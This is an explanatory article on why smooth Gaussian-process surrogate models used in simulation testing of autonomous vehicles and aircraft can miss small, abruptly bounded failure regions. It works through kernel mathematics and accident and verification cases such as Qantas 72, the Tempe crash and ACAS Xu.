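# Why smooth surrogate models miss abrupt failures in autonomous systems

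## What does a surrogate model do in a search for failures?

Engineers test the software of autonomous vehicles and weapons largely in simulation, where they vary the conditions to find those under which the software fails. Every run takes time, so many testers use a *surrogate* to choose the next one. A surrogate is a statistical model that learns from past runs and quickly predicts the results of new ones. Most surrogates assume that similar conditions give similar results. Autonomous systems often break that assumption because their software contains rules and thresholds, so a slight change in conditions can cause quite different behaviour.

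### Scenarios, scores and failures

*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes a typical case, studied with a test tool called RAPT. An underwater vehicle has to reach its waypoints, avoid obstacles that it can detect only by sonar, and get to a recovery point with fuel left. A tester might vary the position of an obstacle, the strength of the current and the start time of the mission. These parameters interact. In the mission used as a case study in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018), the start time sets the tide, which runs at up to 3 m/s, the vehicle's top speed. A vehicle that starts at the wrong hour may burn its fuel against the current and have much less left for a detour around the same obstacle.

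Each choice of values is one *scenario*, a list of numbers x, and the set of all possible choices is the *scenario space*. The *system under test* is the control software running its mission in the simulator. The tester treats it as a black box that takes a scenario and returns a *score* f(x). A positive score means the run passed, a negative score means it failed, and the size of the score is the margin. If the rule is "never come within 10 m of an obstacle", a natural score is the closest approach during the run minus 10 m. A run that passes the obstacle at 18 m scores +8, and a collision scores −10. When a mission has several rules, the usual score is the smallest of the individual scores, so breaking any one rule makes it negative.

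With a score of this kind, looking for failures becomes a minimisation problem. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) defines the task as finding an input to a system model whose output violates a given specification. This task is called *falsification*, and the signed score is called *robustness*. The search moves toward lower scores, aiming to cross zero. A pass-or-fail verdict is enough to judge a run, but it doesn't show how close a passing run came to failure, so *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing automated driving, uses both a yes-or-no verdict on each run and a continuous measure, such as the smallest distance to other traffic, to guide the search.

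A *failure region* is a connected part of the scenario space in which the system fails. A *performance boundary* is the surface across which the outcome changes, for example from pass to fail. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley give an example with a narrow channel between obstacles. When one obstacle is at 0.80 on the map's horizontal axis, the vehicle collides. When the obstacle is at 0.79, the vehicle has room to avoid the collision, calculates that it lacks the fuel to go around, and heads home.

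Scores can change gradually or abruptly at the boundary between passing and failing scenarios. When the score falls gradually from +3 through zero to −3, a tester can see the margins shrinking and knows where to look next. In other cases, it drops from +8 to −10 with nothing in between. A *failure pocket* is a difficult form of this abrupt case, in which a small failure region is surrounded by passing scenarios whose scores don't indicate that it is there.

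Testing every scenario would find the pockets of failure, but there are too many scenarios to run. Mullins's case study has 18 parameters. Ten values for each would make 10¹⁸ scenarios, and at one minute per run a million computers would need about two million years. He submitted a million runs for each of two sampling methods, but a grid of a million points in 18 dimensions has barely more than two values per parameter. One minute per run is also fairly optimistic. Sorokin and colleagues report tens of seconds to several minutes for one high-fidelity driving test. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) notes that a simulated mission can last several hours and that some software cannot run faster than real time.

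Even with fewer parameters, random sampling can miss a small pocket of failures. To study the effects of noise, the underwater team ran each of 40,000 five-parameter scenarios ten times. If a pocket spans a tenth of each parameter's range, it fills one hundred-thousandth of the space, and 40,000 random scenarios would miss it completely about two-thirds of the time.

### The adaptive loop

Testers therefore spend their runs selectively. Details vary between tools, but the loop is much the same everywhere:

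1. The tester fixes the parameters, their ranges and the score, and runs a first batch of scenarios spread evenly over the space without regard to results. This is a *space-filling design*. Natoli and Burke (2018), in *Computer Experiments*, a guide from a US military test-science centre, describe the Latin hypercube as the most common kind. It cuts each parameter's range into as many slices as there are tests and puts one test in each slice. Their rule of thumb is about ten runs per parameter.
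2. The program fits the surrogate to the scores so far. The surrogate then gives every untested scenario a predicted score and, in most designs, a measure of uncertainty.
3. The program looks for the scenario that maximises an *acquisition function*, a formula that turns the two numbers into a single figure for how useful a test there would be. Evaluating the surrogate costs almost nothing next to a simulation, so the program can rate a great many candidates. Mullins's version draws a large random set of them, rates them all and keeps the best batch.
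4. The simulator runs the chosen scenarios and returns their scores.
5. The program adds the new scores to the old ones, refits the surrogate and goes back to step 3.
6. The loop stops at the first negative score if one failure is all the tester wants. Otherwise it usually stops when the budget runs out.

The acquisition function largely determines the search strategy. Write m(x) for the predicted score and s(x) for its standard deviation. A common choice for finding low scores is κ·s(x) − m(x), where the tester sets the number κ. Suppose one candidate has a predicted score of +2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has +6 with a standard deviation of 5. With κ = 0.5 the first wins, because its predicted score is lower. With κ = 2 the second wins, because its larger standard deviation, which makes a failure more likely there, outweighs its higher predicted score.

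*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) points out that a search guided only by uncertainty may waste runs on scenarios of no concern, while one that only exploits what it has found may waste them on the same failure. Other formulas balance the two differently. *Thompson sampling* draws one random function that is consistent with the data and tests where that function is worst. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) pairs it with a score based on time to collision. Mullins wants boundaries more than low scores, so he multiplies the steepness of the predicted score by its uncertainty, each raised to an adjustable power.

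*Bayesian optimisation* uses a surrogate with uncertainty estimates to guide the search for the minimum score. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the dominant technique among those that learn a model of the score. The model is often a Gaussian process.

### What a Gaussian process is

Before any test, a *Gaussian process* (GP) assigns the unknown score of each scenario a bell curve, centred on zero in the simplest version, with a standard deviation of, say, 10 m. It also assigns a correlation to every pair of scenarios, so that a test of one can carry information about others. Rasmussen and Williams, in the textbook chapter *Regression*, define a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here, each scenario's score is one variable.

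Suppose a single noise-free test returned the score y, and the score of an untested scenario has correlation ρ with it. The predicted score for the untested scenario is ρ·y, and its standard deviation shrinks from the starting value σ to σ√(1 − ρ²). The prediction is therefore close to y, with little uncertainty, when ρ is near 1, while the starting guess and its uncertainty barely change when ρ is near 0.

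With n tests, the same reasoning gives two formulas:

m(x) = cᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ c

Here x is the untested scenario, m(x) is its predicted score (the posterior mean), and s²(x) is the variance of that prediction (the posterior variance), whose square root is the standard deviation. The column y holds the scores from the n tests. The *kernel* k gives the covariance between the scores of any two scenarios, which is their correlation multiplied by the variance σ². The column c holds the kernel values between x and each of the n tests, and cᵀ is c written as a row. K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between the tests, I is the identity matrix, and τ² is the variance of the noise in a score, which is zero if the simulator always returns the same score for the same scenario.

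The first formula is a weighted sum of the observed scores. Tests that correlate strongly with x tend to get large weights, and the inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so that five tests in nearly the same spot do not count as five separate pieces of evidence. The second formula starts from the variance before any testing, k(x, x), and subtracts the reduction due to the tests. Once the kernel is fixed, this reduction depends on the locations of the tests but not on their scores y.

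### What the kernel assumes

Everything now depends on k. Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, attributes almost all of a GP's behaviour away from its data to the choice of kernel. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Covariance Functions*, a later chapter of the same textbook, explain what the choice expresses: a basic assumption that inputs close together are likely to have similar outputs, with the kernel defining "close". The standard kernels let the correlation fade with the distance r between two scenarios:

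Squared exponential: k(r) = σ² exp(−r²/(2ℓ²))

Matérn 3/2: k(r) = σ² (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

Matérn 5/2: k(r) = σ² (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/(3ℓ²)) exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

The number ℓ is the *length scale*, roughly how far one has to move through the scenario space before the score can change much. The table continues the earlier example, with one noise-free test result of +8 m and a σ of 10 m.

| Distance from the test | Correlation, squared exponential | Correlation, Matérn 3/2 | Predicted score (squared exponential) | Standard deviation (squared exponential) |
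|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ℓ | 0.88 | 0.78 | +7.1 m | 4.7 m |
| 1 ℓ | 0.61 | 0.48 | +4.9 m | 8.0 m |
| 2 ℓ | 0.14 | 0.14 | +1.1 m | 9.9 m |
| 3 ℓ | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.1 m | 10.0 m |

Each kernel encodes a different assumption about how smooth the score is. Functions drawn from a squared-exponential GP have derivatives of every order. Rasmussen and Williams cite the statistician Michael Stein, who argued that this much smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes and recommended the Matérn family instead. In the mean-square sense, a Matérn 3/2 process has one derivative and a Matérn 5/2 process has two.

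But all three kernels rule out a jump at any location chosen in advance. The expected squared difference between two scores is 2(k(0) − k(r)), which shrinks to zero as the distance r between the scenarios does. For the obstacle that moved from 0.80 to 0.79, with a length scale of 0.1 along that axis and σ again 10 m, the squared-exponential kernel gives a typical difference of 1 m before any testing, and the rougher Matérn 3/2 gives about 1.6 m. A drop from +8 to −10 is a difference of 18 m, far larger than either.

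Nobody knows ℓ in advance, so the software usually estimates it, along with σ and τ, by picking the values that make the observed scores most probable. A poor value of ℓ distorts the fit. In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams generate data with a length scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, then fit the model with the length scale fixed at other values. At a length scale of 3, the estimated noise rises to 0.89 because the model treats real variation in the function as noise. At 0.3, the noise estimate falls almost to zero, and the error bars widen quickly between data points.

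All three kernels are also *stationary*, meaning they depend only on the separation between two scenarios and not on where the pair lies. Moving an obstacle by 0.01 in open water, where the vehicle has plenty of space, counts as the same change as moving it by 0.01 at the mouth of the channel. A tester can give each parameter its own length scale, so that the start time matters more than the position of a minor obstacle, but each length scale still applies across the whole space.

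### Why testers use it anyway

When the score is smooth, these assumptions reduce the number of tests needed, because each test gives information about a whole neighbourhood and a modest number of neighbourhoods can cover the range that matters. Ten runs per parameter would come to 180 for Mullins's 18-parameter mission, compared with the million he submitted for each method, although Natoli and Burke add that more complex models need more runs. The GP also provides the uncertainty that the acquisition function uses, and with a noise-free simulator it reproduces every observed score exactly.

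A Gaussian process (GP) surrogate can be very accurate. Gramacy's textbook *Surrogates*, in the chapter *Gaussian Process Regression*, calls the method "nearly unbeatable" for relatively smooth relationships with little noise. In one of Rasmussen and Williams's examples, a GP predicted a joint torque of a robot arm from 21 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration, and left about 1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 7.5% for a linear model. More than 44,000 training cases were available, so the example is better evidence that GPs are accurate than that they need little data.

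Robot-arm torques follow mostly from physics, but a mission score also depends on software, and researchers are more cautious about modelling it. Natoli and Burke warn that a GP is not assured to interpolate well in a region without data. Elimelech and colleagues note that complex or composite specifications can undermine the smoothness assumption and make the optimisation much less effective. Sorokin and colleagues avoid modelling the score of the whole driving system because it depends on perception, planning, control and environment together and is hard to approximate. Their model predicts only whether a simulator that needs little compute and one that needs much more will give the same verdict.

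The standard method uses a smooth surrogate to look for abrupt changes. The 2017 paper by Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues defines a performance boundary as a place where performance has a discontinuity or a large change, and then uses a GP to search for it. This can work if tests land on both sides of the boundary, because the predicted score then becomes steep between them. If all the tests land on the passing side, the surrogate has only smoothly varying passing scores to learn from. If the real score drops abruptly between those tests, what does the surrogate predict there, and how uncertain is that prediction?

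## How do mode switches, decision rules and neural controllers create isolated failures?

A score drops abruptly only when something in the run changes abruptly, and in an autonomous system that is usually the software. Small changes in conditions mostly cause small changes in how water and air push a vehicle. But code that compares a number with a threshold has only two possible results, so a tiny change in a number near the threshold can switch the result.

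A failure pocket must be small as well as abruptly bounded. If the failure region filled half the scenario space, almost any spread of tests would land in it. Small regions tend to arise when several conditions must hold at the same time.

### How behaviour jumps

Many controllers work in *modes*, discrete states such as transit, avoid and return home, each with its own behaviour. Suppose an underwater vehicle switches from transit to avoid when it detects an obstacle within 30 m, then turns right and ends up 200 m off its track. If the obstacle lies 20 m to the left of the track, moving it by 10 cm slightly shifts the moment of the switch and the rest of the run, so a mode switch need not make the path jump. The path jumps where the vehicle only just meets the switching condition. The vehicle turns if the obstacle is 29.9 m from the track, but carries straight on if it is 30.1 m away. Its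 closest approach to that obstacle is about 30 m either way. But if a second obstacle stands 200 m to the right of the track, the vehicle may hit it after turning, whereas it would never go near it by carrying straight on.

A threshold with a timer or a memory makes the outcome depend on when things happen as well as on how large they are. Under a rule such as "reject a sensor that has been wrong for more than a second", a 1.01 s fault triggers rejection but a 0.99 s fault does not. If the rejection lasts for the rest of the mission, so does the effect of that 20-millisecond difference. The controller's clock also affects the outcome, because a controller that decides once a second acts a full second late if it just misses its threshold at one tick. An aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second would then be 3 degrees off its heading, which would move it about 1,050 ft sideways over the next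 20,000 ft unless later commands corrected it.

Route planners also change behavior abruptly, because they score several routes and take the one with the lowest score. The lowest score varies continuously as long as each route's score does, but the chosen route switches when two routes tie for lowest, and the new route may pass hazards that the old one avoided. When a gap closes, a route disappears, and the next best may have a much higher score. In the narrow channel that Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley describe, moving one obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on the map's axis changed the outcome from a collision to an early return home.

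Many neural controllers have the same structure as the planner. The network scores every available action and the software carries out the one with the best score, so a tiny change in the inputs can change which action is chosen.

### Scoring jumps and steep slopes

Some jumps come from the tester's scoring rather than the vehicle's behaviour. If a vehicle passes an obstacle at 10.1 m in one run and 9.9 m in the next, its behaviour has hardly changed, but a 10 m rule changes the result from pass to fail. A fixed penalty for every violation has the same effect. Scoring the margin by which a run passes or fails removes the jump, often without new runs because the logs already contain the distances. Taking the smallest of several such scores creates a kink where one rule takes over from another, but no jump, because the two scores are equal at that point.

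Scoring the margin doesn't help when the vehicle's path jumps and the two paths have different margins. But a jump in the path doesn't always show up in the score. Without the second obstacle in the sonar example, the vehicle would have taken two quite different paths at 29.9 m and 30.1 m, with nearly the same score.

A true jump can also be hard to tell from a very steep slope. Suppose the score is +8 m with an obstacle at 0.79 and −10 m with it at 0.80. A tester can halve the interval, keep the half in which the sign changes, and repeat. After ten halvings, the two positions are about 0.00001 apart. If the scores are still +8 and −10, the average slope between them is about 1.8 million metres per unit of the map, which is still finite. More runs can raise this figure but can't prove that the score jumps, though reading the code can.

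A steep slope in the score affects a surrogate model in almost the same way as a jump. If the score falls from +8 to −10 within a hundredth of the distance between neighbouring tests, no test is likely to land on the slope.

### Why conjunctions make pockets

Suppose a failure requires three conditions at once, each of which depends on its own variable and holds on 5% of that variable's range. The failure region then fills 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of the scenario space, or one scenario in 8,000. A fourth condition of the same kind would make it one in 160,000.

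Exactly two of the three conditions hold in 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.71% of the space, which is 57 times the volume of the failure region. If the software behaves differently only when all three hold, every one of these neighbouring scenarios can pass with an ordinary score and a good margin, and the tester cannot tell that one more condition would have caused a failure.

The multiplication works only if the conditions depend on separate variables. If all three depended on the speed of the current, they might coincide, making the region as large as 5%, or exclude each other, so that the failure never happens.

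A failure is also easier to find when its condition has one threshold instead of two. If current speed ranges from 0 to 3 m/s and the system fails above 2.85 m/s, the failure region is the top 5% of the range. It lies at the edge of the scenario space, so a tester who tries extreme values has a good chance of finding it. If the system fails only when a second event comes between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds after the first, shorter and longer delays both pass, and testing extreme values misses the failure.

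### Qantas flight 72

A condition with two edges caused one of the best-documented accidents of this kind. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 ft from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down without any command from the pilots. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, attributes the dive to a fault in one sensor unit combined with a limitation in the flight control software.

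The aircraft had three such units. Among other things they supplied the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle is too large, so the software pushes the nose down if the angle gets too high. For most measurements the flight control computers used the middle one of the three values, which makes a single wild value harmless. ATSB explains why the angle of attack was different. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, so when the aircraft slips sideways both can be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor 1 on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and protected it with further rules:

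- In normal operation they limited how fast the average could change.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If any sensor's value stayed too far from the middle value for more than 1 second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- At the end of the 1.2 seconds they took one fresh average and used it as it stood, with no limit on the change and no new comparison between the three sensors.

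These rules handled nearly every kind of bad data.

| Signal from sensor 1 | Response of the computers | Effect on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| One short spike | Used the last good average for 1.2 s | None |
| A wrong value that persisted | Used the last good average, rejected the unit after 1 s | None |
| A second spike that ended before the 1.2 s did | Ignored it | None |
| A second spike that began after the 1.2 s | Started another 1.2 s period | None |
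| A second spike present when the 1.2 s ended | Accepted it as valid | Nose-down command |

To get through, the first spike had to last less than a second, or the computers would have rejected the unit. A second spike then had to be under way 1.2 seconds after the first began. If spikes last 0.4 seconds, the second has to start between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds after the first. If a tester varied the delay between the two starts from 0 to 60 seconds, only 0.7% of that range would be dangerous. The unit must also send repeated spikes and mark them as valid, which narrows the conditions for failure further.

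Sensor unit 1 began to do this about two minutes before the dive. The true angle of attack was about 2 degrees, and most of the spikes read 50.6. When Airbus later reproduced the dive in simulation, the computers held 2.3 degrees for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the average of 50.6 and 2.3, about 26 degrees. The stall protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and at the same time a second protection, which counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, added 6 more. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sidesticks had no effect. The dive threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

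The second dive was milder partly because of a mode switch. Faults detected during the two dives switched the computers from their normal mode to a reduced one without stall protection, leaving only the 6 degrees from the other mechanism. An angle of attack above 30 degrees triggers the same switch. Under the rules ATSB describes, a spike of 60 degrees would have produced an average of 31 degrees, triggering the switch and probably making the first dive gentler than it was with the actual spike of 50.6 degrees. A tester who assumed that larger errors are more dangerous could have missed the more severe dive.

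The flight recorder stored 42 angle-of-attack spikes from that flight, and the aircraft dived twice. The recorder may well have missed other spikes, because it took one sample a second while the unit sent 16. The same unit on the same aircraft had shown the same fault in September 2006. The crew switched off its air data after 30 minutes, and the fault never affected the flight controls. The 2008 flight is the only known case in which the flaw led to a dive, in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340.

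That figure is a poor guide to the size of the pocket, because most of the rarity came from the sensor fault, which appeared only three times in more than 128 million hours of unit operation. Once the fault was present, timing that the software could not handle occurred twice in a single flight.

Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second memory after an A340 test flight in December 1991, when sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong and an earlier version of the software rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Its safety assessment listed a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but identified only one cause, two units giving wrong values at once, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The engineers had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the software could handle them. Airbus told the investigators that simulating every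 combination of inputs was not practical, as its simulator had several hundred inputs. According to the ATSB (2011) file on the safety issue, Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory after the accident and added a check for oscillating values.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The problem was that the car's software discarded too much tracking history. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software predicted an object's path from its class and tracking history. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. If the new class was "other", the software treated the object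 as stationary.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a "vehicle". Over the next three seconds, the class alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other", then changed to "bicycle". Each time it changed, the software lost her history and went back to predicting that she would stay still. When a class lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. None of these predictions put her in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as "other" again and planned a route around her. At 1.2 seconds, it classified her as a "bicycle" and predicted that she would cross the car's path, and the planned route was no longer possible.

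The braking rules treated any need to brake harder than 7 m/s² as an emergency, and in an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced the delay because it was worried about false alarms. After that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if this would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

The resulting jump in impact speed can be estimated for a car doing 43 mph when the second is over. At 7 m/s², ignoring the time it takes to build up braking force, the car needs just under 27 m to stop, so it stops in time for a pedestrian 27 m away. If she is 26 m away, full braking would still reduce the impact speed to about 5 mph, but the software doesn't use it, and the car hits her at close to its original speed.

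It is unclear whether the crash fell within a small, isolated set of failure conditions. The reconstruction covers only this crash, and showing how the outcome varied around it would require runs in which the woman set out slightly earlier or walked slightly faster. The software also had no standard goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, which suggests a broader weakness. Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history when an object's class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if this only reduces the severity of a collision. Under that braking rule, impact speed rises continuously from zero as the available distance shrinks, which removes this particular jump.

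### Continuous networks, discontinuous choices

Neural networks might seem to be an exception, because a widely used kind, the *ReLU network*, is continuous. It passes its inputs through a series of layers, each of which computes

xᵢ₊₁ = max(0, Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that enters layer i, and training sets the weights Wᵢ and the offsets bᵢ. The last layer leaves out the maximum. Multiplying, adding and replacing negative numbers with zero are continuous operations, so the whole chain is continuous, and its outputs can change steeply but don't jump.

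A neural controller can change its command abruptly even when its network's outputs change smoothly, because the system selects a command by comparing those outputs. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied networks that score each possible manoeuvre, after which the system issues the one with the highest score. Suppose that the score for a left turn is 0.50 + 2u and the score for a right turn is 0.50 − 2u, where u is a small shift in the other aircraft's position. At u = 0.001 the scores are 0.502 and 0.498, and the aircraft turns left. At u = −0.001 it turns right, although each score has changed by only 0.004.

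The most thoroughly studied example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its original logic, a very large lookup table, about a thousandfold into 45 small ReLU networks. Each network takes the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the *intruder*), its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: do nothing, turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The prototype selects a network using the previous advisory (one of five) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (divided into nine values). In most analyses, it issues one advisory a second.

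This system therefore combines a memory, a switch between networks, a clock and a choice of the best score, which makes it sensitive to small differences in calculation. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues ran 1,000 random simulations of each of ten encounters in two programs that calculate the same flight in slightly different ways. In seven encounters, the positions from the two programs agreed to within a hundred-millionth of a foot. In two others, the programs issued different advisories at one step, and the positions then differed by up to about 270 ft in one encounter and 1,140 ft in the other.

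No aircraft came to harm in any of the ten encounters. In one encounter, the aircraft is overtaking a much slower one straight ahead. If it starts more than about 2,000 ft to the left, it turns left; otherwise it turns right. Two nearly identical scenarios on either side of that threshold therefore lead to opposite turns, and both pass.

### Searching backward from collisions

Whether such jumps ever end in a collision is a question about the *closed loop*, in which each advisory moves the aircraft and so changes the inputs to the next one. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the prototype was safe over its whole operating range. They made assumptions in its favour: perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies straight, and an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly and exactly. A collision meant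 that the aircraft came within 500 ft of each other horizontally when they had no vertical separation. Their method starts from the collisions and works backward:

1. Divide all possible collision states into cells according to position, heading, both speeds, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout. The first attempt had 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
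3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which the system would really have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat, one second at a time. If no states are left, the cell is safe. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a path from an ordinary start to a collision.
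5. Replay that start without any rounding. If the replay ends safely, make the grid finer and search again.

The search usually found real collisions in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder catches a slow aircraft even though the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range. The aircraft's low speed contributes as much to this collision as the software logic, and Bak and Tran think a longer range might fix it. In a more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight, and the system turns it back into the intruder's path.

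A third collision occurs at the end of a 159-second encounter. A few seconds before impact, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder's bearing passes from −π to π. These values represent the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump, which comes only from how the software represents angles, the likely root cause.

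For comparison, random simulation was run under the same assumptions, 100 times with both aircraft at the same altitude and 100 times with their vertical separation shrinking. Each run covered 1.5 million scenarios.

| | Same altitude | Vertical separation shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of collisions per 1.5 million random runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest speed of the protected aircraft in a collision found at random | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
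| Speed of the protected aircraft in a collision found by backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

An average of 0.07 collisions per batch means about seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches found none. The case with shrinking separation is harder because a random scenario must also start with the right value for the time until the separation is gone.

About 0.0011% of the scenarios sampled at the same altitude ended in a collision. That is the combined share of all the unsafe regions, so it doesn't show whether the failures lie in one thin region or in thousands of tiny pockets. The speeds suggest some clustering. In the collisions found by random sampling at the same altitude, the protected aircraft averaged 133 ft/s, close to the lower limit of 100, and the intruder averaged 998 ft/s. Much of the danger therefore lies near an edge of the scenario space,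 at least in speed. The faster cases found by backward search are better candidates for isolated pockets. But Bak and Tran give individual counterexamples without mapping the miss distances around them, so it remains open whether a tester trying nearby scenarios would have seen the margins shrink.

### Proofs of safety and their limits

Other closed-loop studies have proved safety under narrower conditions. Bak and Tran also proved it for a protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, but only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs. They found a collision in the original system at 964.1 ft/s, just below that range.

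Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed the five networks that handle aircraft at the same altitude. They proved the networks safe in ten encounters, each with fixed speeds, a decision every two seconds, and a starting position that could vary by 5,000 ft either way along one axis and 200 ft along the other. This result is compatible with the collisions Bak and Tran reported, since ten small regions leave most of the operating range unexamined.

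Julian and Kochenderfer had already proved the safety of two simplified systems related to this one, one that issues climbs and descents and one that issues turns. The proof for the vertical system held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², but failed at 6 ft/s². Because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go, a proof can fail even when no collision would occur.

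When the analysis of the vertical system allowed a pilot delay of three seconds, it reached many collision states. These arise because the system's advice can keep reversing. An intruder is slightly above, so the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb and the aircraft passes above the intruder. A climb now has the better score, so the advice reverses. With the delay, the reversals can continue until the aircraft collide. A rule against repeated reversals removed the problem. In the turning system, position errors of up to 5% were enough to make the proof fail, because in many regions the system could then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn.

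Results for vertical avoidance remain mixed. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that researchers had both proved and disproved the correctness of one neural network system for this task, but only for special cases.

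## Why is a Gaussian process confident about places it has never tested?

If every test so far has missed a failure pocket, it is reasonable for a surrogate to predict a pass there. But the standard deviation of that prediction should be large where nobody has tested, and in a Gaussian process (GP) it can be tiny.

### Locations count and scores do not

The scores y don't appear in the formula for a GP's variance, which *Regression* describes as a property of the Gaussian distribution.

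Suppose two testers run the same scenarios, each on a different vehicle. One vehicle passes every run with a margin near +8 m, while the other's margin jumps between +8 m and −10 m. If both testers use the same kernel settings, their surrogates give identical standard deviations at every untested scenario, even though the second vehicle is far more erratic.

Scores can affect the uncertainty only through the settings: the length scale ℓ, the signal standard deviation σ and the noise τ. We first hold these fixed to see what the formula does alone.

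### A pocket between two tests

Suppose tests are spaced 0.1 apart along a line and all score +1. The assumed mean is 1, σ is 1, ℓ is 0.2, and the simulator has no noise. A narrow pocket halfway between two of the tests has a true score of −1.

The midpoint is 0.05 from each neighbour, and the neighbours are 0.1 from each other. With only those two tests, the variance formula reduces to

s² = 1 − 2k(0.05)² / (1 + k(0.1))

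The squared-exponential kernel gives k(0.05) = 0.969 and k(0.1) = 0.882, so the variance is 0.00195 and the standard deviation is 0.044. The predicted score is +1 because both neighbours scored the assumed mean. The failure threshold at 0 is about 23 standard deviations from that prediction, and the true score is about 45 from it.

The result depends heavily on the kernel. The roughest kernel in the Matérn family is Matérn 1/2, also called the *exponential kernel*, k(r) = σ² exp(−r/ℓ). The functions it describes are continuous but too jagged to have a slope.

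| Kernel, with ℓ = 0.2 | Standard deviation at the midpoint | Standard deviations to the threshold | Stated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Matérn 1/2) | 0.49 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.18 | 5.6 | about 1 in 80 million |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.10 | 9.6 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| Squared exponential | 0.044 | 23 | about 1 in 10¹¹³ |

All four models fit the same scores from the same tests perfectly, so the differences in the last column come entirely from what each kernel assumes about smoothness. The contrast is sharper when the models use the four nearest tests. The squared-exponential standard deviation drops to about 0.007, while the exponential one stays at 0.49 because, under that kernel, tests beyond the nearest one on each side add no information.

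A contradictory score does not increase the predicted uncertainty either, as long as the model's settings stay fixed. If the right-hand neighbour had scored −1, the squared-exponential prediction at the midpoint would be −0.03, and the standard deviation would still be 0.044. If the score is really a step from +1 to −1, the true value at the midpoint is either +1 or −1, and both are about 22 standard deviations or more from the prediction.

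The comparison suggests that a squared-exponential standard deviation is a poor measure of the chance of failure when the software's behavior may change abruptly. Testers can refit with a rougher kernel to see how much a conclusion depends on assuming smoothness, though the comparison does not establish that they should switch to the exponential kernel.

The exponential kernel gives the same 2% chance of failure at the midpoint of every gap, whether or not there is a pocket, so it doesn't help the tester decide where to look. It also uses tests inefficiently where the score is smooth. Reducing its midpoint standard deviation to 0.044 would require tests about 0.0008 apart, or nearly 130 times as many. And the 2% depends on the length scale. With ℓ = 2 instead of 0.2, the standard deviation falls to 0.16 and the predicted chance of failure to less than one in a billion.

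### Fitting the settings to passing runs

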